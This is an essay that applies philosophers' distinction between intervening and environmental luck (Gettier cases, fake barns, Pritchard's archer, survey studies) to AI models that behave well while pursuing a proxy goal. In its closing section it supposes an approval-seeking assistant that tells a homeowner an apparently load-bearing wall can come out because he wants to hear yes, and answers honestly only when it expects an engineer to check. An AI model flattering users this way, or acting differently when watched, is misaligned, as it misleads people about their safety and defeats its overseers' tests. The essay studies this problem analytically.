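# Intervening and environmental luck in AI models that behave well by pursuing a proxy

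## Being right by luck, and AI models that behave well for the wrong reason

Epistemic luck covers the ways a person can come to hold a true belief by accident. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, distinguish several kinds. In *intervening luck*, an accident connects the belief to the truth, and the believer's ability does not explain the success. In *environmental luck*, ability does explain the success, but in surroundings where the same ability could easily have led to a mistake. The distinction applies to actions as well as beliefs, and it can help describe a problem in artificial intelligence. A model can do what its developers want while pursuing something else, because the two happen to call for the same actions.

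### Justified true belief

The idea that luck and knowledge exclude each other goes back at least to Plato. In the *Theaetetus*, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* recounts, Socrates points out that a jury may reach the right verdict because a skilled speaker swayed it or because it believed hearsay. The jurors then have a true belief but not knowledge. The same is true of a card player who correctly guesses that the top card of a shuffled 32-card deck is the jack of hearts.

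So knowledge takes more than true belief. Until 1963 most epistemologists held that the missing ingredient was justification, meaning good grounds for the belief. On that account a person S knows a proposition P if and only if:

1. P is true,
2. S believes that P, and
3. S has justification for believing that P.

Most epistemologists take justification to be fallible, meaning that good evidence makes a belief very probable without guaranteeing that it is true. They accept this standard because requiring a guarantee would leave people knowing nearly nothing. If evidence had to rule out every conceivable error, the card player would not know the top card even after seeing it face up on the table, since he might be hallucinating.

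Gettier (1963) showed in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that the weaker standard leaves a gap. In one of the paper's two examples, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he will get the job himself, and he also has ten coins in his own pocket. His conclusion is true and well supported, yet he does not know it. The example assumes only that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over to whatever the person validly deduces from it.

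A simpler case predates Gettier's paper. Someone glances at a clock that reads 9:12 and correctly believes that it is 9:12, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. A minute later, the same glance would have produced a false belief. *Knowing what knowing is* (Cambridge University Press, 2018) reports that Bertrand Russell included the case in his 1948 book *Human Knowledge*, and Griffin (2015) credits him with having largely anticipated Gettier. In *My Philosophical Development*, Russell calls it the stock example of a true belief that is not knowledge. He was arguing there against the idea that any true belief counts as knowledge. The case works just as well against the idea that knowledge is justified true belief if we add that the clock has kept good time for years, so the person has good reason to trust it.

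The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm supplied another standard case. A woman looks into a field and sees a hairy dog that she mistakes for a sheep. A real sheep is standing behind the dog, where she cannot see it. Her belief that there is a sheep in the field is true, and her evidence for it is as good as people normally have. But the real sheep played no part in producing her belief, and she would believe the same thing if it had wandered off that morning. A piece of bad luck (the dog) spoils her observation, and then an unrelated piece of good luck (the hidden sheep) makes her belief true anyway.

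### Fake barns and a lucky archer

In the next case, the observation is sound. *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman, 1976) describes Henry, who is driving through the countryside with his son and naming what they see: a cow, a tractor, a silo, a barn. He has excellent eyesight, a clear view and enough time to look, so most people would agree that he knows the last object is a barn. But the district he has just entered is full of papier-mâché barn fronts, with no back walls or interiors, which travelers on the road invariably take for real barns. Henry is looking at a real barn and has not yet come across any of the fakes. After learning this, most people want to take back the claim that he knows it is a barn.

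The three-part definition cannot explain the difference between the two stages, because Henry's belief is true and his evidence is the same in both. Goldman's earlier theory could not explain it either. It required the fact to cause the belief, and the barn does cause Henry's belief, through ordinary sight. Goldman then proposed that a person knows something only if he can tell the actual situation apart from the *relevant* alternatives in which the belief would be false. A fake barn on that spot was always possible, but the fakes nearby make it a relevant alternative. Goldman left open how near or how numerous the fakes must be, and asked whether it would matter if the only ones were in Sweden. Later epistemologists developed a related idea, the safety condition, which requires that a belief formed in the same way could not easily have been false. They still dispute whether Henry lacks knowledge.

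Unlike the woman at the field, who never sees the sheep that makes her belief true, Henry sees the barn he is talking about. His eyesight works properly, and if he is lucky, it is in where he happened to look.

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard extended the contrast between intervening and environmental luck from belief to action. In *Achievements, Luck and Value* (2010), he describes an archer called Archie who shoots skillfully and hits his target. In one version, a freak gust of wind blows the arrow off course and a second blows it back. The hit is not to Archie's credit, despite his skill, because it resulted from the two gusts cancelling out. In the other version, there is no wind. Archie picks one of several targets, aims well and hits it. Unknown to him, every other target has a forcefield that would have repelled the arrow.

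Both shots could very easily have failed, but Pritchard still counts the shot among the forcefields as a real achievement, which he defines roughly as a success that comes about because of the agent's ability. He calls the luck in the gusts case "intervening" because the gusts came between the archer's skill and the hit, and the luck in the forcefield case "environmental" because nothing did. In another of his examples, a violinist performs superbly in a room that, unknown to her, has water pressing on its walls from all sides. The performance is still entirely hers, even though the water could have broken in at any moment.

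### What training leaves open

An AI model is a program that turns inputs into outputs using a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train the model rather than writing out its behavior as rules. A training program gives the model an example, scores the model's output, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

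The score depends on behavior alone. For a model h and a situation x, let ℓ(h, x) be the loss, a number that is higher the worse the model's response. Let D be the *training distribution*, the range of situations, with their frequencies, from which the training examples come. Training then tries to make the average loss small:

L(h) = average of ℓ(h, x), with x drawn from D

Suppose two models respond identically in every situation that D can produce, but for different reasons. Their average losses are equal, so the loss can't determine which one training produces, however long it runs. This is true even if the two would behave completely differently in a situation outside D. Which model training produces depends on other things, such as the design of the network and which pattern is easier to learn.

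For example, two parents may want their daughter to cross the road only when the pedestrian light is green. For a month they walk her to school, praise her when she crosses on green and hold her back when she steps out on red. She may learn to watch the light, or she may learn to step out whenever the adults around her do. The adults on that street always wait for green, so she would behave the same way and earn the same praise in either case.

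Crossing on green is the *intended goal*, the thing the parents (or, for a model, the developers) want pursued. Moving with the adults is a *proxy*, something else that calls for the same actions in some range of situations. A *separating case* is a situation in which the two call for different actions, such as when a jogger runs across on red one morning. The old street is a *benign environment* for the proxy because it has few or no separating cases. If the family moves to a city where adults cross on red whenever they see a gap, that is a *distribution shift*, a change in the range or frequency of situations between training and use. The girl has not changed. Her parents had watched her only on the old street, so they could not tell from her steps which lesson she had learned.

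*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) uses "proxy" somewhat differently, to mean the loss function and data distribution that developers train on, taken together. It defines the alignment problem as the gap between this proxy and the true objective. The sense that matters for luck is what the trained model ends up pursuing. The two senses are connected, and one of the paper's examples fits both. A cow detector that has only seen cows in grassy fields may come to rely on the grass, and then fail to recognize a cow on sand.

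Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, draws on work by DeGrave and colleagues to describe a medical case of the same form, a model for detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The images with and without Covid came from separate collections, which differed, among other things, in how much space showed above the patients' shoulders. The model performed very well in testing, partly because it had learned to use this difference, but less well on images from elsewhere.

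The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two ways developers can end up with a model that pursues a proxy. In *goal misspecification*, they give the model a flawed goal. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. In *goal misgeneralization*, the model learns the wrong lesson from its training data. For example, an agent that had always found a coin in the same spot kept heading there after researchers moved the coin. The girl on the school run is a case of goal misgeneralization, because her parents praised the right thing but never had occasion on that street to correct her.

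More varied training helps, but rare cases that separate the proxy from the intended objective can have very little effect even when they are in the data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a self-driving car that learns by predicting what human drivers would do. Model A predicts slightly better than model B on wide, empty roads but does worse when a rare hazard appears. Because hazards are rare, A can get the better average score while being catastrophically less safe. For example, if one situation in 100,000 is a hazard and each collision counts as a loss of 1, a model that hits the obstacle half the time adds only 0.000005 to its average loss, which a trivial improvement on ordinary roads outweighs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the general point that a finite amount of feedback steers behavior strongly but guarantees neither that the model learns the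 intended objective nor that good behavior lasts outside the conditions of training and testing.

### Two ways for a proxy to do no harm

A model that pursues a proxy can therefore behave well for a long time, and the philosophers' distinction suggests two explanations. Sometimes the good result depends on an accident. The girl follows the jogger into the road on red, and the approaching van turns off into a side street. Her proxy had already led her wrong, and she was safe only because of something unrelated to it. In other cases the good result depends on a benign environment. On the old street her proxy took her across safely every morning, and it would have kept doing so until the adults around her changed their habits. If AI models are lucky in these same two ways, the kind of luck affects how long the good behavior will last, which tests would expose the proxy, and what would fix it.

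Vandenburgh has already made parts of this comparison, likening a reliable Covid detector that relies on shoulder space to a stopped clock, and distribution shift to fake barns. A detector that mistakes SARS for Covid gives dependable diagnoses where SARS hardly occurs. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct Covid diagnoses are lucky, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead. Vandenburgh asks whether the people who use such a model can know that its outputs are true, which leaves open what goal a model pursues when it acts.

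*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) reports experiments closer to action, in which language models recommended ways to speed up computer programs. The recommended changes often worked even though the models gave the wrong explanation of why. Only 41% of the models' hypotheses matched what was happening in the machine, but the success rate of their recommendations was 31 percentage points higher. Chacón Sartori classes these successes as Gettier-style luck. But the paper also suggests that the models had absorbed sound rules of thumb from their training text, and following a sound rule of thumb is more reliable than depending on a chance event.

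The analogy between the philosophical cases and AI models is imperfect and needs testing against particular cases. Vandenburgh concedes that reading a clock is a good method undermined by a broken clock, whereas the X-ray model's method itself depends on luck. The fake barns raise a similar difficulty. Henry is trying to identify barns and is good at it, but a model pursuing a proxy may be just as competent at something its developers never wanted.

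## What philosophers' cases show about the two kinds of luck

People often know things that they were lucky to find out. In *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Carter imagines a student, Emma, who learns an obscure fact about Napoleon from a very good history professor. She is in that class only because of a registrar's computer error, and the professor she would otherwise have had would not have mentioned the fact. Emma was lucky to learn it, but she knows it. Carter also imagines James, who narrowly escapes a car wreck. He is lucky to have a working brain, and so to know anything at all, but nobody would conclude that he knows nothing.

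It is a matter of luck that Emma has her evidence and that James can think. Carter calls this *situational luck*, in which it is a matter of luck that the person has the true belief. In *veritic luck*, a term Carter takes from Pritchard, it is a matter of luck that the belief is true, given how the person formed it. A gambler who feels certain that a fair coin will land heads, and is right, has veritic luck. The woman who mistakes a dog for a sheep also has it, as does Henry among the fake barns. Intervening luck and environmental luck are both forms of veritic luck.

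Likewise, luck in training an AI model is separate from luck in using it. Training may not determine whether a model learns the intended goal or a proxy, so its developers are lucky if it learns the intended goal. But the model's later good behavior is then no luckier than Emma's belief about Napoleon.

### When a belief could easily have been false

Philosophers explain "could easily have been false" in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way that things might have been, and it is close to ours if little would have had to go differently. In *Anti-risk Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard (2020) counts an event as lucky if it happens in the actual world but not in close possible worlds where the relevant initial conditions are the same. On this account, luck comes in degrees. A journalist is luckier if a sniper's bullet misses her by inches than if it misses her by several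 feet, because less would have had to change for the bullet to hit.

An outcome can be improbable but close, meaning that little would have had to change for it to happen. A losing lottery ticket had only a minute chance of winning, but it would have won if a few colored balls had fallen differently. Pritchard contrasts this with the North Korean soccer team winning the World Cup, which may have similarly long odds but is a far more distant possibility. So even when a success had a very low chance of failing, failure may have been close.

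The safety condition applies this idea to belief. Suppose a person S believes P, having formed the belief by method M. The belief is *safe* if and only if:

- in nearly all nearby worlds in which S uses M to form a belief about whether P, that belief is true.

In a stricter version, there must be no exceptions at all among the very closest worlds.

To judge whether a belief is safe, we have to count only the nearby worlds in which the person uses the same method. Suppose a commuter always checks the timetable, but one morning she guesses that her train leaves at 8:40 and happens to be right. In most nearby worlds she checks as usual and gets the time right, so counting those worlds would make her belief look safe. But in most of the worlds where she guesses, she is wrong. The result also depends on how broadly we describe the method. Henry's method could easily have misled him if it is judging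 roadside buildings by their fronts, but it could hardly have done so if it is looking at this particular building.

Pritchard has since come to think that epistemologists should ask about risk instead of luck. We judge whether an event was lucky by asking whether it could easily have failed to happen, but to assess a risk we must first specify a bad outcome. The difference matters for a cautious person who correctly believes something but could easily have withheld belief. Her true belief seems to count as lucky for that reason, even though her caution is a merit. Yet she ran little risk of forming a false belief.

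### Why Pritchard requires ability as well

The sheep and barn cases are alike if we judge them by safety alone. The woman at the field could easily have been wrong, because the sheep might have wandered off, and so could Henry, because he might have been looking at a different building. We have to ask what explains each person's success to tell the cases apart.

In *Knowledge-How and Cognitive Achievement*, Carter and Pritchard change their sheep case so that the farmer is looking at a real sheep, in surroundings where sheep-shaped objects could easily have fooled her. This time she is right because she can see a sheep. They call a true belief that comes about because of ability a *cognitive achievement*, and the farmer has one only in the changed case.

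Wind can produce intervening luck, as when two gusts cancel out, but it can also produce environmental luck. Carter and Pritchard describe an archer who happens to release her arrow at the one moment when no gust will touch it. Her shot comes as close to failing as one blown by two gusts, but nothing interferes with it, so the hit is due to her alone. However close an attempt comes to failing, environmental luck leaves the link between ability and success intact, because what nearly happened doesn't help explain what did happen.

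On Pritchard's account, knowledge therefore needs both safety and ability, because a belief can have either without the other. Henry's belief comes from ability but is not safe. In a standard example, a device implants beliefs about the current temperature in the mind of a man called True Temp, and they are always correct. His beliefs are safe, because they could not easily be false, but they do not come from any ability of his.

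| Case | Does ability explain the success? | Is the belief safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing a barn in an ordinary district | Yes | Yes |
| Henry among the fake barns | Yes | No |
| The sheep behind the dog | No | No |
| True Temp | No | Yes |

Pritchard calls this two-part theory *anti-luck virtue epistemology*. Its ability condition is fairly weak. A visitor can come to know where the station is by asking someone in a city where the locals are helpful and well informed. She has to use some judgment, for instance by not asking an obvious tourist, but most of the credit belongs to the person who answers. Carter and Pritchard therefore argue that someone can have knowledge without cognitive achievement, as well as the reverse.

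The theory depends on the claim that environmental luck does not prevent a success from being an achievement. Carter explains Pritchard's reasoning in order to reject that claim, but he defends it in his paper with Pritchard.

### The view that ability is enough

Virtue epistemologists explain knowledge by the abilities of the knower. Those who hold the *robust* version say that knowledge is true belief reached through intellectual ability, with no separate safety condition. Kelp (2011), in *In Defence of Virtue Epistemology*, points out that this view can explain why knowledge is worth more than a lucky true belief. People value a shot that hits because of skill more than one that hits because two accidents cancelled out, and on this view knowledge is also success through ability.

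The robust view also gives the expected answer about the sheep, since the woman's eyesight does not explain why she is right. Henry's case is harder, because if Archie's shot among the forcefields is an achievement, then Henry's belief appears to be one too, and the robust view implies that he knows he is looking at a barn.

The philosopher Ernest Sosa accepts this, with a qualification. He distinguishes *animal knowledge*, which is true belief due to ability, from *reflective knowledge*, which also requires a competent judgment that the belief is due to ability. Henry has animal knowledge of the barn but lacks reflective knowledge, because he is right to trust his eyes in that district only by luck. Sosa thinks that people who deny that Henry knows are noticing his lack of reflective knowledge.

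Kelp finds this unsatisfactory, partly because such cases need not be as strange as a county of fake barns. Liz looks out of her kitchen window and correctly recognizes her colleague Tony, unaware that his identical twin is just around the corner. Gina, a diamond expert, picks a stone at random from a handful in which all but one are fakes that only elaborate laboratory procedures would expose. She happens to pick the real diamond, and her usual test leads her to believe that it is real. Kelp argues that it would be very unwise to give Gina the authority to tell a buyer that the stone is real. Although a buyer who wants only that stone will get a diamond, anyone who relies on Gina for the rest of the handful will get fakes.

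John Greco, another defender of the robust view, denies that Henry has the ability to spot barns. On his definition, a person has the ability to reach a result R in conditions C, relative to an environment E, if she reaches R at a high rate across the relevantly close worlds in which C and E stay the same. What we count as part of C and E depends on our purposes. Greco thinks hidden forcefields on other targets are irrelevant when we judge an archer, so Archie keeps his ability. But we rely on other people for information, so we care whether they can cope with misleading surroundings. Once E includes the barn fronts, Henry doesn't succeed at a high rate, so he lacks the ability.

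The verdict therefore depends on which ability we mean, and García Rodríguez (2018), in *Fake Barns and Our Epistemological Theorizing*, traces the whole disagreement to an ambiguity on that point. A person may be able to tell barns from cows, tractors and silos without being able to tell them from barn fronts. Similarly, if an art student passes an entrance exam by telling Velázquez's paintings from Goya's and Murillo's, his success does not show that he could recognize a forged Velázquez.

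García Rodríguez thinks Henry's belief is an achievement of the less demanding ability but not of the more demanding one, so Henry has only limited knowledge that there is a barn ahead. This would explain why experts' judgments differ so much. García Rodríguez lists Pritchard as holding that Henry has an achievement without knowledge, Greco as holding that he has neither, and John Turri as holding that he has both, and lists Sosa twice. If García Rodríguez is right, the claim that a success came from ability is incomplete unless we specify what it is an ability to do and which alternatives it can tell apart.

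### Luck in which world one inhabits

According to a newer defense of the robust view, philosophers reason in a circle about safety. They cite the fake barns to show that knowledge requires safety, but they explain why Henry does not know by saying that his belief could easily have been false. The proposed way out is to check whether safety is required for any other achievement that excludes some kinds of luck.

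Holding a justified belief takes more than believing something for which one has good evidence. In an example of Turri's, two jurors hear strong evidence that a defendant is guilty. One concludes from the evidence that he is. The other also believes he is guilty, but only because she read tea leaves to decide what the evidence shows. Her belief fits the evidence by accident, so she gets no credit for it.

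Fahim comes to an art gallery for his surprise party. The walls are red. His host, Efe, had installed red spotlights to deepen the color, but the bulbs burned out a few minutes before Fahim arrived. Fahim believes that the walls are red because they look red, which is a good reason. If the bulbs had lasted, he would have been in a position to know that red light was falling on the walls, and their appearance would not have been a good enough reason. His justified belief could easily have been unjustified, but he still deserves full credit for it.

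A variant concerns knowledge directly. This time Efe plans to paint the red walls white and use spotlights to make them look red for the party. The clerk at the hardware store sells her blue paint by mistake, and Efe has no time to exchange it, so she leaves the walls and the lights alone. Fahim arrives, sees the red walls, and believes they are red. If the clerk had not made the mistake, Fahim would have been looking at white walls under red light, and his belief would have been false. He still seems to know that the walls are red. If so, knowledge does not require safety.

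The other comparison is with *moral worth*, which an action has if it is right and the agent does it for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only to protect his reputation does the right thing, but his action has no moral worth. As with justified belief, someone who does right by accident gets no credit.

Danny, who loves dogs fanatically, lives in a duplex next to an elderly couple who rarely go out. One morning the couple tell her that they will be at a church bazaar all day. When she drives home at lunch to walk her foster dog, Cinnamon, the building is full of smoke. She runs in at some risk to herself and rescues the dog. She seems to have done the right thing for the right reasons. But if the couple had stayed home, she would have rescued Cinnamon instead of them, and that would have been wrong.

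Fahim and Danny are lucky to be in the possible world they are in. They could easily have failed, but they deserve credit for succeeding. If justified belief and moral worth are compatible with this kind of luck, we should expect knowledge to be compatible with it too, unless there is a reason to treat knowledge differently.

One of two possible objections depends on what the right reasons for an action are, and philosophers disagree about that. Some say they are the features that make the action right, such as the dog's being in danger. Others say the right reason is the fact that the action is right. If Danny acted on that fact, she could not have acted for the same reason if the couple had been at home, because saving the dog would not have been right. Her case would then not show that the same good reason could easily have led her wrong.

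The other difficulty is that Henry's situation may differ from Fahim's. Fake barns actually stand along Henry's road, whereas nothing around Fahim is misleading, and the threat to Fahim's belief exists only in other possible worlds. One can therefore grant that Fahim knows and still deny that Henry does, or decide that the difference is unimportant and conclude that Henry knows too.

Danny is the character most like a model that pursues a proxy. Saving her dog and doing the right thing require the same action when the neighbors are out, but different actions when they are home. She may not deserve credit even for what she did on the day of the fire, since someone who properly valued the lives in that building would not have been ready to leave the couple behind. Even if she does, once the couple learn what she would have done, they have good reason not to count on her in a fire. Deserving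 credit for one act is separate from being reliable in the next, and the argument from Danny's case concerns only credit.

### Knowing how to do something

Much of what an agent needs to act well is know-how, and many philosophers think know-how is compatible with more luck than factual knowledge is. Carter and Pritchard use this to argue against *reductive intellectualism*, the theory that knowing how to do something is knowing some fact, such as that a certain procedure is a way to do it. They argue that the two can't be the same if environmental luck rules out the factual knowledge but not the know-how.

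Carter and Pritchard's main example adapts a case by the philosopher Yuri Cath. In Cath's case, Charlie looks up how to change a light bulb in a book of household jobs. The disgruntled author filled the book with false instructions, but in this one copy a printing error replaced the page on light bulbs with a correct one. Cath holds that Charlie knows how to change the bulb but does not know that following the page's instructions is a way to do it. Carter and Pritchard think the case is unclear, because the luck is intervening. In their version, Charlie picks up a genuine, authoritative guide from among fakes that would have misled him. They say he clearly knows how to change a light bulb, even though he could easily have read the wrong book.

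Carter and Pritchard say the same about understanding why something happened. Campbell comes home and finds his house burned down. If a man dressed up as a fire officer tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire, and this happens to be true, Campbell does not understand why the house burned. If he instead asks a real fire officer who is standing among impostors, they think he does understand, although they deny that he *knows* why it burned.

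Carter and Pritchard hold that success alone is not enough for know-how. Sally, for example, tries to ride a bicycle and always stays upright, but only because a benevolent demon keeps her up. Her own ability never makes any difference, so they conclude that she does not know how to ride. They propose that anyone who succeeds at a task through her ability knows how to do it, and that anyone who knows how to do it is in a position to succeed through her ability.

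If this is correct, a person surrounded by fakes can remain fully competent without knowing the facts she acts on. We can then learn something about her from her good performance, but not how she would have done if she had been holding a fake.

### Surveys

Each of these arguments relies at some point on intuitions about an imagined person, and philosophers' intuitions may not be typical. Several teams have asked members of the public about such cases.

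For *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues (2014) recruited 234 people on the streets of New Brunswick, New Jersey, and in New York City parks. They analyzed 169 responses after dropping participants who failed simple comprehension questions. Each person read about Gerald, who is driving with his son through an area where a tornado has destroyed most of the buildings and the townspeople have put up house fronts in their place. Gerald correctly points out a cow and a real house. Some participants rated whether he knew that he saw a cow, and others whether he knew that he saw a house, on a scale from 0 ("Doesn't Know") to 6 ("Knows"). The researchers also varied whether Gerald had already passed many of the fake houses.

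When Gerald had passed no fakes, the average rating was 5.05 for the cow and 4.11 for the house. When he had passed many, it was 5.19 and 4.51. So the fakes lowered the ratings somewhat, but most people still leaned toward saying that Gerald knew. The number of fakes he had already passed made no detectable difference, but the participants' age did. People aged 30 or under gave nearly identical ratings for the cow and the house (4.93 and 4.89), while people over 30 gave 5.34 for the cow and 3.64 for the house. Colaço and colleagues suggest that older people may be more averse to risk, or may have been wrong more often when they felt sure. They caution that something else that varies with age could be responsible, and that the middle of such a scale is hard to interpret.

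Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw (2015), in *Knowledge and Luck*, compared different kinds of luck in four experiments. The first, with 135 participants, concerned an ecologist studying a species of squirrel, who spots one through binoculars and records it. In an ordinary version, 81% said that he knew the squirrel was there. When lookalike prairie dogs had moved into the area, 67% still said so, a drop too small to be statistically significant in a sample of that size. When the animal was in fact a prairie dog, only 16% said that he knew.

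In the next two experiments, the squirrel the ecologist saw leaves the area, but his belief stays true because of another squirrel. In one experiment, with 141 participants, this change lowered the share who said he knew from 88% to 66%. In the other, with 576 participants, 54% said he knew when a similar squirrel had moved into the same valley, and 42% when the other squirrel had been hibernating on the far side of the zone.

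The last experiment gave 813 participants a new story. A shopper buys a stone sold as a diamond, puts it in her pocket and leaves the store. Participants judged whether she knows, as she leaves, that there is a diamond in her pocket.

| What happens | Share who said that she knows |
|---|---|
| She buys a diamond, and nothing else happens | 90% |
| She buys a diamond, and a thief tries to steal it but fails | 83% |
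| A thief steals her diamond, and someone slips another into her pocket | 55% |
| A thief steals her diamond, but her grandmother once sewed one into the pocket | 39% |
| She buys a fake, a thief steals it, and someone slips in a diamond | 38% |
| She buys a fake, a thief steals it, but her grandmother once sewed a diamond into the pocket | 19% |
| She buys a fake, and nothing else happens | 12% |

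A danger that came to nothing barely affected people's judgments, but an accident that changed *why* the belief was true affected them a great deal, even though the belief was true either way. The participants drew nearly the same distinction as the one between environmental and intervening luck, which they had presumably never heard of. Unlike Pritchard, however, most of them thought that someone could still have knowledge despite a danger that failed to materialize.

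A later study, *Registered Replication Report* (Hall and colleagues, 2024), qualifies this. It tested the squirrel story and two similar ones on a large, multinational sample. The odds that a participant would say the person knew were 1.86 times as high in ordinary cases as in cases with counterfeits nearby. Hall and colleagues calculated a similar ratio, 2.00, from Turri and colleagues' first experiment, but that sample was so small that the plausible range ran from 0.77 to 5.21. Environmental luck therefore seems to make people slightly less willing to say that someone knows something, and the original experiment was too small to detect this effect. About 43% of Hall and colleagues' participants denied that the person knew even in the ordinary cases, which suggests that many people have a demanding standard for knowledge or read the question strictly. FORRT's *Knowledge and luck*, an entry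 in a database of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

*Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action* (Pavese, Henne and Beddor 2023) has the most detailed results on action. It uses pairs of stories in which someone acts on a true belief and succeeds, but in one story of each pair the belief is true only by luck. In one pair, a desert guide leads thirsty travelers north toward what looks like water. Either she has seen a real pool, or she has seen a mirage and there happens to be a pool there anyway. In another, a spy has to send a signal at exactly 4 p.m. and relies on a clock that, in the lucky version, stopped exactly 24 hours earlier. Participants rated from −50 to 50 whether the person knew the relevant fact, knew how to do what she did, and did it intentionally. The table gives the average ratings for know-how and intention.

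| Story | Participants | Knows how: without luck / with luck | Acted intentionally: without luck / with luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the right person by email, post or phone | 478 | 40.0 / 3.8 | 43.1 / −9.8 |
| Losing a lottery on purpose | 157 | 39.0 / −6.7 | 43.7 / 2.1 |
| Leading travelers to water | 159 | 18.1 / −19.4 | 28.3 / −10.8 |
| Sending a signal by the clock | 157 | 44.4 / 40.3 | 44.2 / 13.9 |
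| The same, with a more specific question | 158 | 46.5 / 31.3 | 46.4 / 11.5 |

Luck made people much less willing to say that the action was intentional, and in every story except the spy's it also made them less willing to credit the person with know-how. Pavese and colleagues suspected that participants took the know-how question to be whether the spy generally knew how to send a signal on time, which she did. When the researchers asked specifically about that Tuesday and that device, luck lowered the ratings, though by less than in the other stories. The spy was still generally competent despite the broken clock, but her success that day did not come from that competence.

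These findings do not refute Carter and Pritchard's claim about know-how, because all the cases are either lotteries or involve a belief that an accident made true, and none resembles a genuine manual among fakes. Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd tested such a case in 2019, in which Charlie takes the only correct manual from a library shelf. People tended to agree that he knew how to change the bulb. But, as Pavese and colleagues point out, those without philosophical training also tended to agree that he knew the method was a way to do it. So ordinary judgment supports the claim that know-how is compatible with environmental luck, but not the contrast with factual knowledge that the argument against intellectualism depends on.

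Surveys can show whether a judgment that philosophers call obvious is widely shared, and which details of a story change it. They also guard against philosophers seeing in a case what their theories lead them to expect, which is one reason Pavese and colleagues give for running theirs. But counting answers cannot show whether Henry knows, because the majority may be confused or using "know" loosely. Colaço and colleagues take no position on whether there is a correct answer. Others draw stronger conclusions from surveys. Turri, for example, has used them to argue that epistemologists should stop requiring knowledge to come from reliable abilities, and has proposed an alternative he calls *abilism*.

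Pritchard and Sosa disagree about whether to call Henry's belief knowledge, but they agree that he is right because he saw a barn, and that he would have been wrong about the next apparent barn along the road.

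## Sorting cases of a model that pursues a proxy

Nobody appears to have published an application of Pritchard's distinction between intervening and environmental luck to the goals of AI models. Any such application therefore has to be constructed, but it can build on work on related questions, such as Vandenburgh's and Chacón Sartori's. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) turns the fake barns case into an experiment on a machine's predictions. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) apply a different part of epistemology to the problem, namely arguments that use the evolutionary origins of our values to cast doubt on them.

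Suppose developers train an assistant by having users rate its answers. The developers want true answers, but the assistant has come to seek approval. It gives whichever answer it expects the user to rate highest, where "expects" is only shorthand for how its output depends on what the user writes. The separating cases are the conversations in which the user would rate a false answer higher than a true one.

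People often ask this assistant whether they can take out a wall. If the wall is load-bearing, the floor above may come down. One homeowner plainly hopes to hear yes. Everything he describes suggests that the wall is load-bearing, but the assistant tells him that his plan is sound. He takes out the wall, and the floor above holds because a previous owner had put in a steel beam above the ceiling, which neither the homeowner nor the assistant knew about.

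Suppose instead that only structural engineers have ever used the assistant, in training or since. They check every answer and approve only of true ones. To please them, the assistant always works out whether the wall is load-bearing and reports the result.

Or suppose most users are homeowners who reward good news, but today an engineer asks about removing a wall. The assistant infers from her wording that she will check the answer. It works out that the wall can be removed and tells her so.

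In all three situations, the pleasing answer was also the true one. We can sort them by asking what explains that coincidence and how near the separating cases are, meaning how little would have had to change for the pleasing answer to be false.

| Who asks | Why was the pleasing answer true? | How near are the separating cases? | Closest philosophical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A homeowner with a hidden beam | A previous owner happened to install a beam | Very near: the same kitchen without the beam | The sheep behind the dog |
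| Only engineers | Engineers approve only of true answers | Far, as long as nobody else uses the assistant | A barn in an ordinary district |
| One engineer among many homeowners | This user approves only of true answers | Very near: the next homeowner | Henry among the fake barns |

### Which situation resembles the fake barns

The homeowner's case is one of intervening luck because the beam made the assistant's answer true but had nothing to do with why the assistant gave it. The assistant would have told him the same thing in a kitchen with no beam.

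When the lone engineer asks, the facts about the wall help to explain the answer. If the wall had been load-bearing, the assistant would have told her so, because she would have caught the mistake. Philosophers call this property *sensitivity*. *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem* (Pritchard, 2015) defines a true belief as sensitive, roughly, if the person would not have held it on the same basis had it been false. Of the answers to the engineer and the homeowner, only the engineer's passes the equivalent test. But the next person to ask will probably be a homeowner, who will be told whatever he hopes to hear. The engineer received a sound answer from an assistant that misleads most of the people around her, much as Henry correctly identified a barn on a road where his eyes would nearly always have misled him.

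The example differs from Henry's case because the audience varies rather than the objects. A barn front standing where the barn is would have fooled Henry, but the walls in the example are not deceptive. In this respect, the engineer is more like the one target without a forcefield, which Archie happened to choose. Still, in each of these cases nothing intervened between the ability and the success, and failure could easily have happened.

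When only engineers use the assistant, it is like a driver in ordinary barn country. He relies on the look of a barn just as Henry does, and nobody doubts that he knows what he sees. *Knowledge, Justification, and Adequate Reasons* (2014) treats the step from "it looks like a barn" to "it is a barn" as a rule that a driver may follow in ordinary country but not in Henry's county. Henry's reason is true, since the thing does look like a barn, but it is not adequate where there are fakes. Similarly, "an engineer would approve of this" is an adequate reason to think an answer true, but "this user would approve of it" is not.

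Whether the engineers are lucky depends on who else could easily have been using the assistant. Suppose the company plans to open it to the public in March, and an engineer gets a true answer in January. If only engineers had accounts in January, that answer could not easily have been false, whatever happens in March. But suppose the company had meant to open it at New Year and missed the date because someone mislaid a form. Then homeowners could easily have been using it already. Pritchard discusses a similar version of the barn case, in which the district contains no fakes but could very easily have contained some. He thinks the driver's belief is still subject to environmental luck, though he grants that people feel even less inclined to deny that the driver knows.

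Developers, however, usually want to know whether the record from January gives them reason to open the assistant in March. For that purpose, the homeowners count as nearby because they are about to arrive. Vandenburgh similarly holds that a robust model needs to withstand only the changes in its surroundings that people expect it to meet in use.

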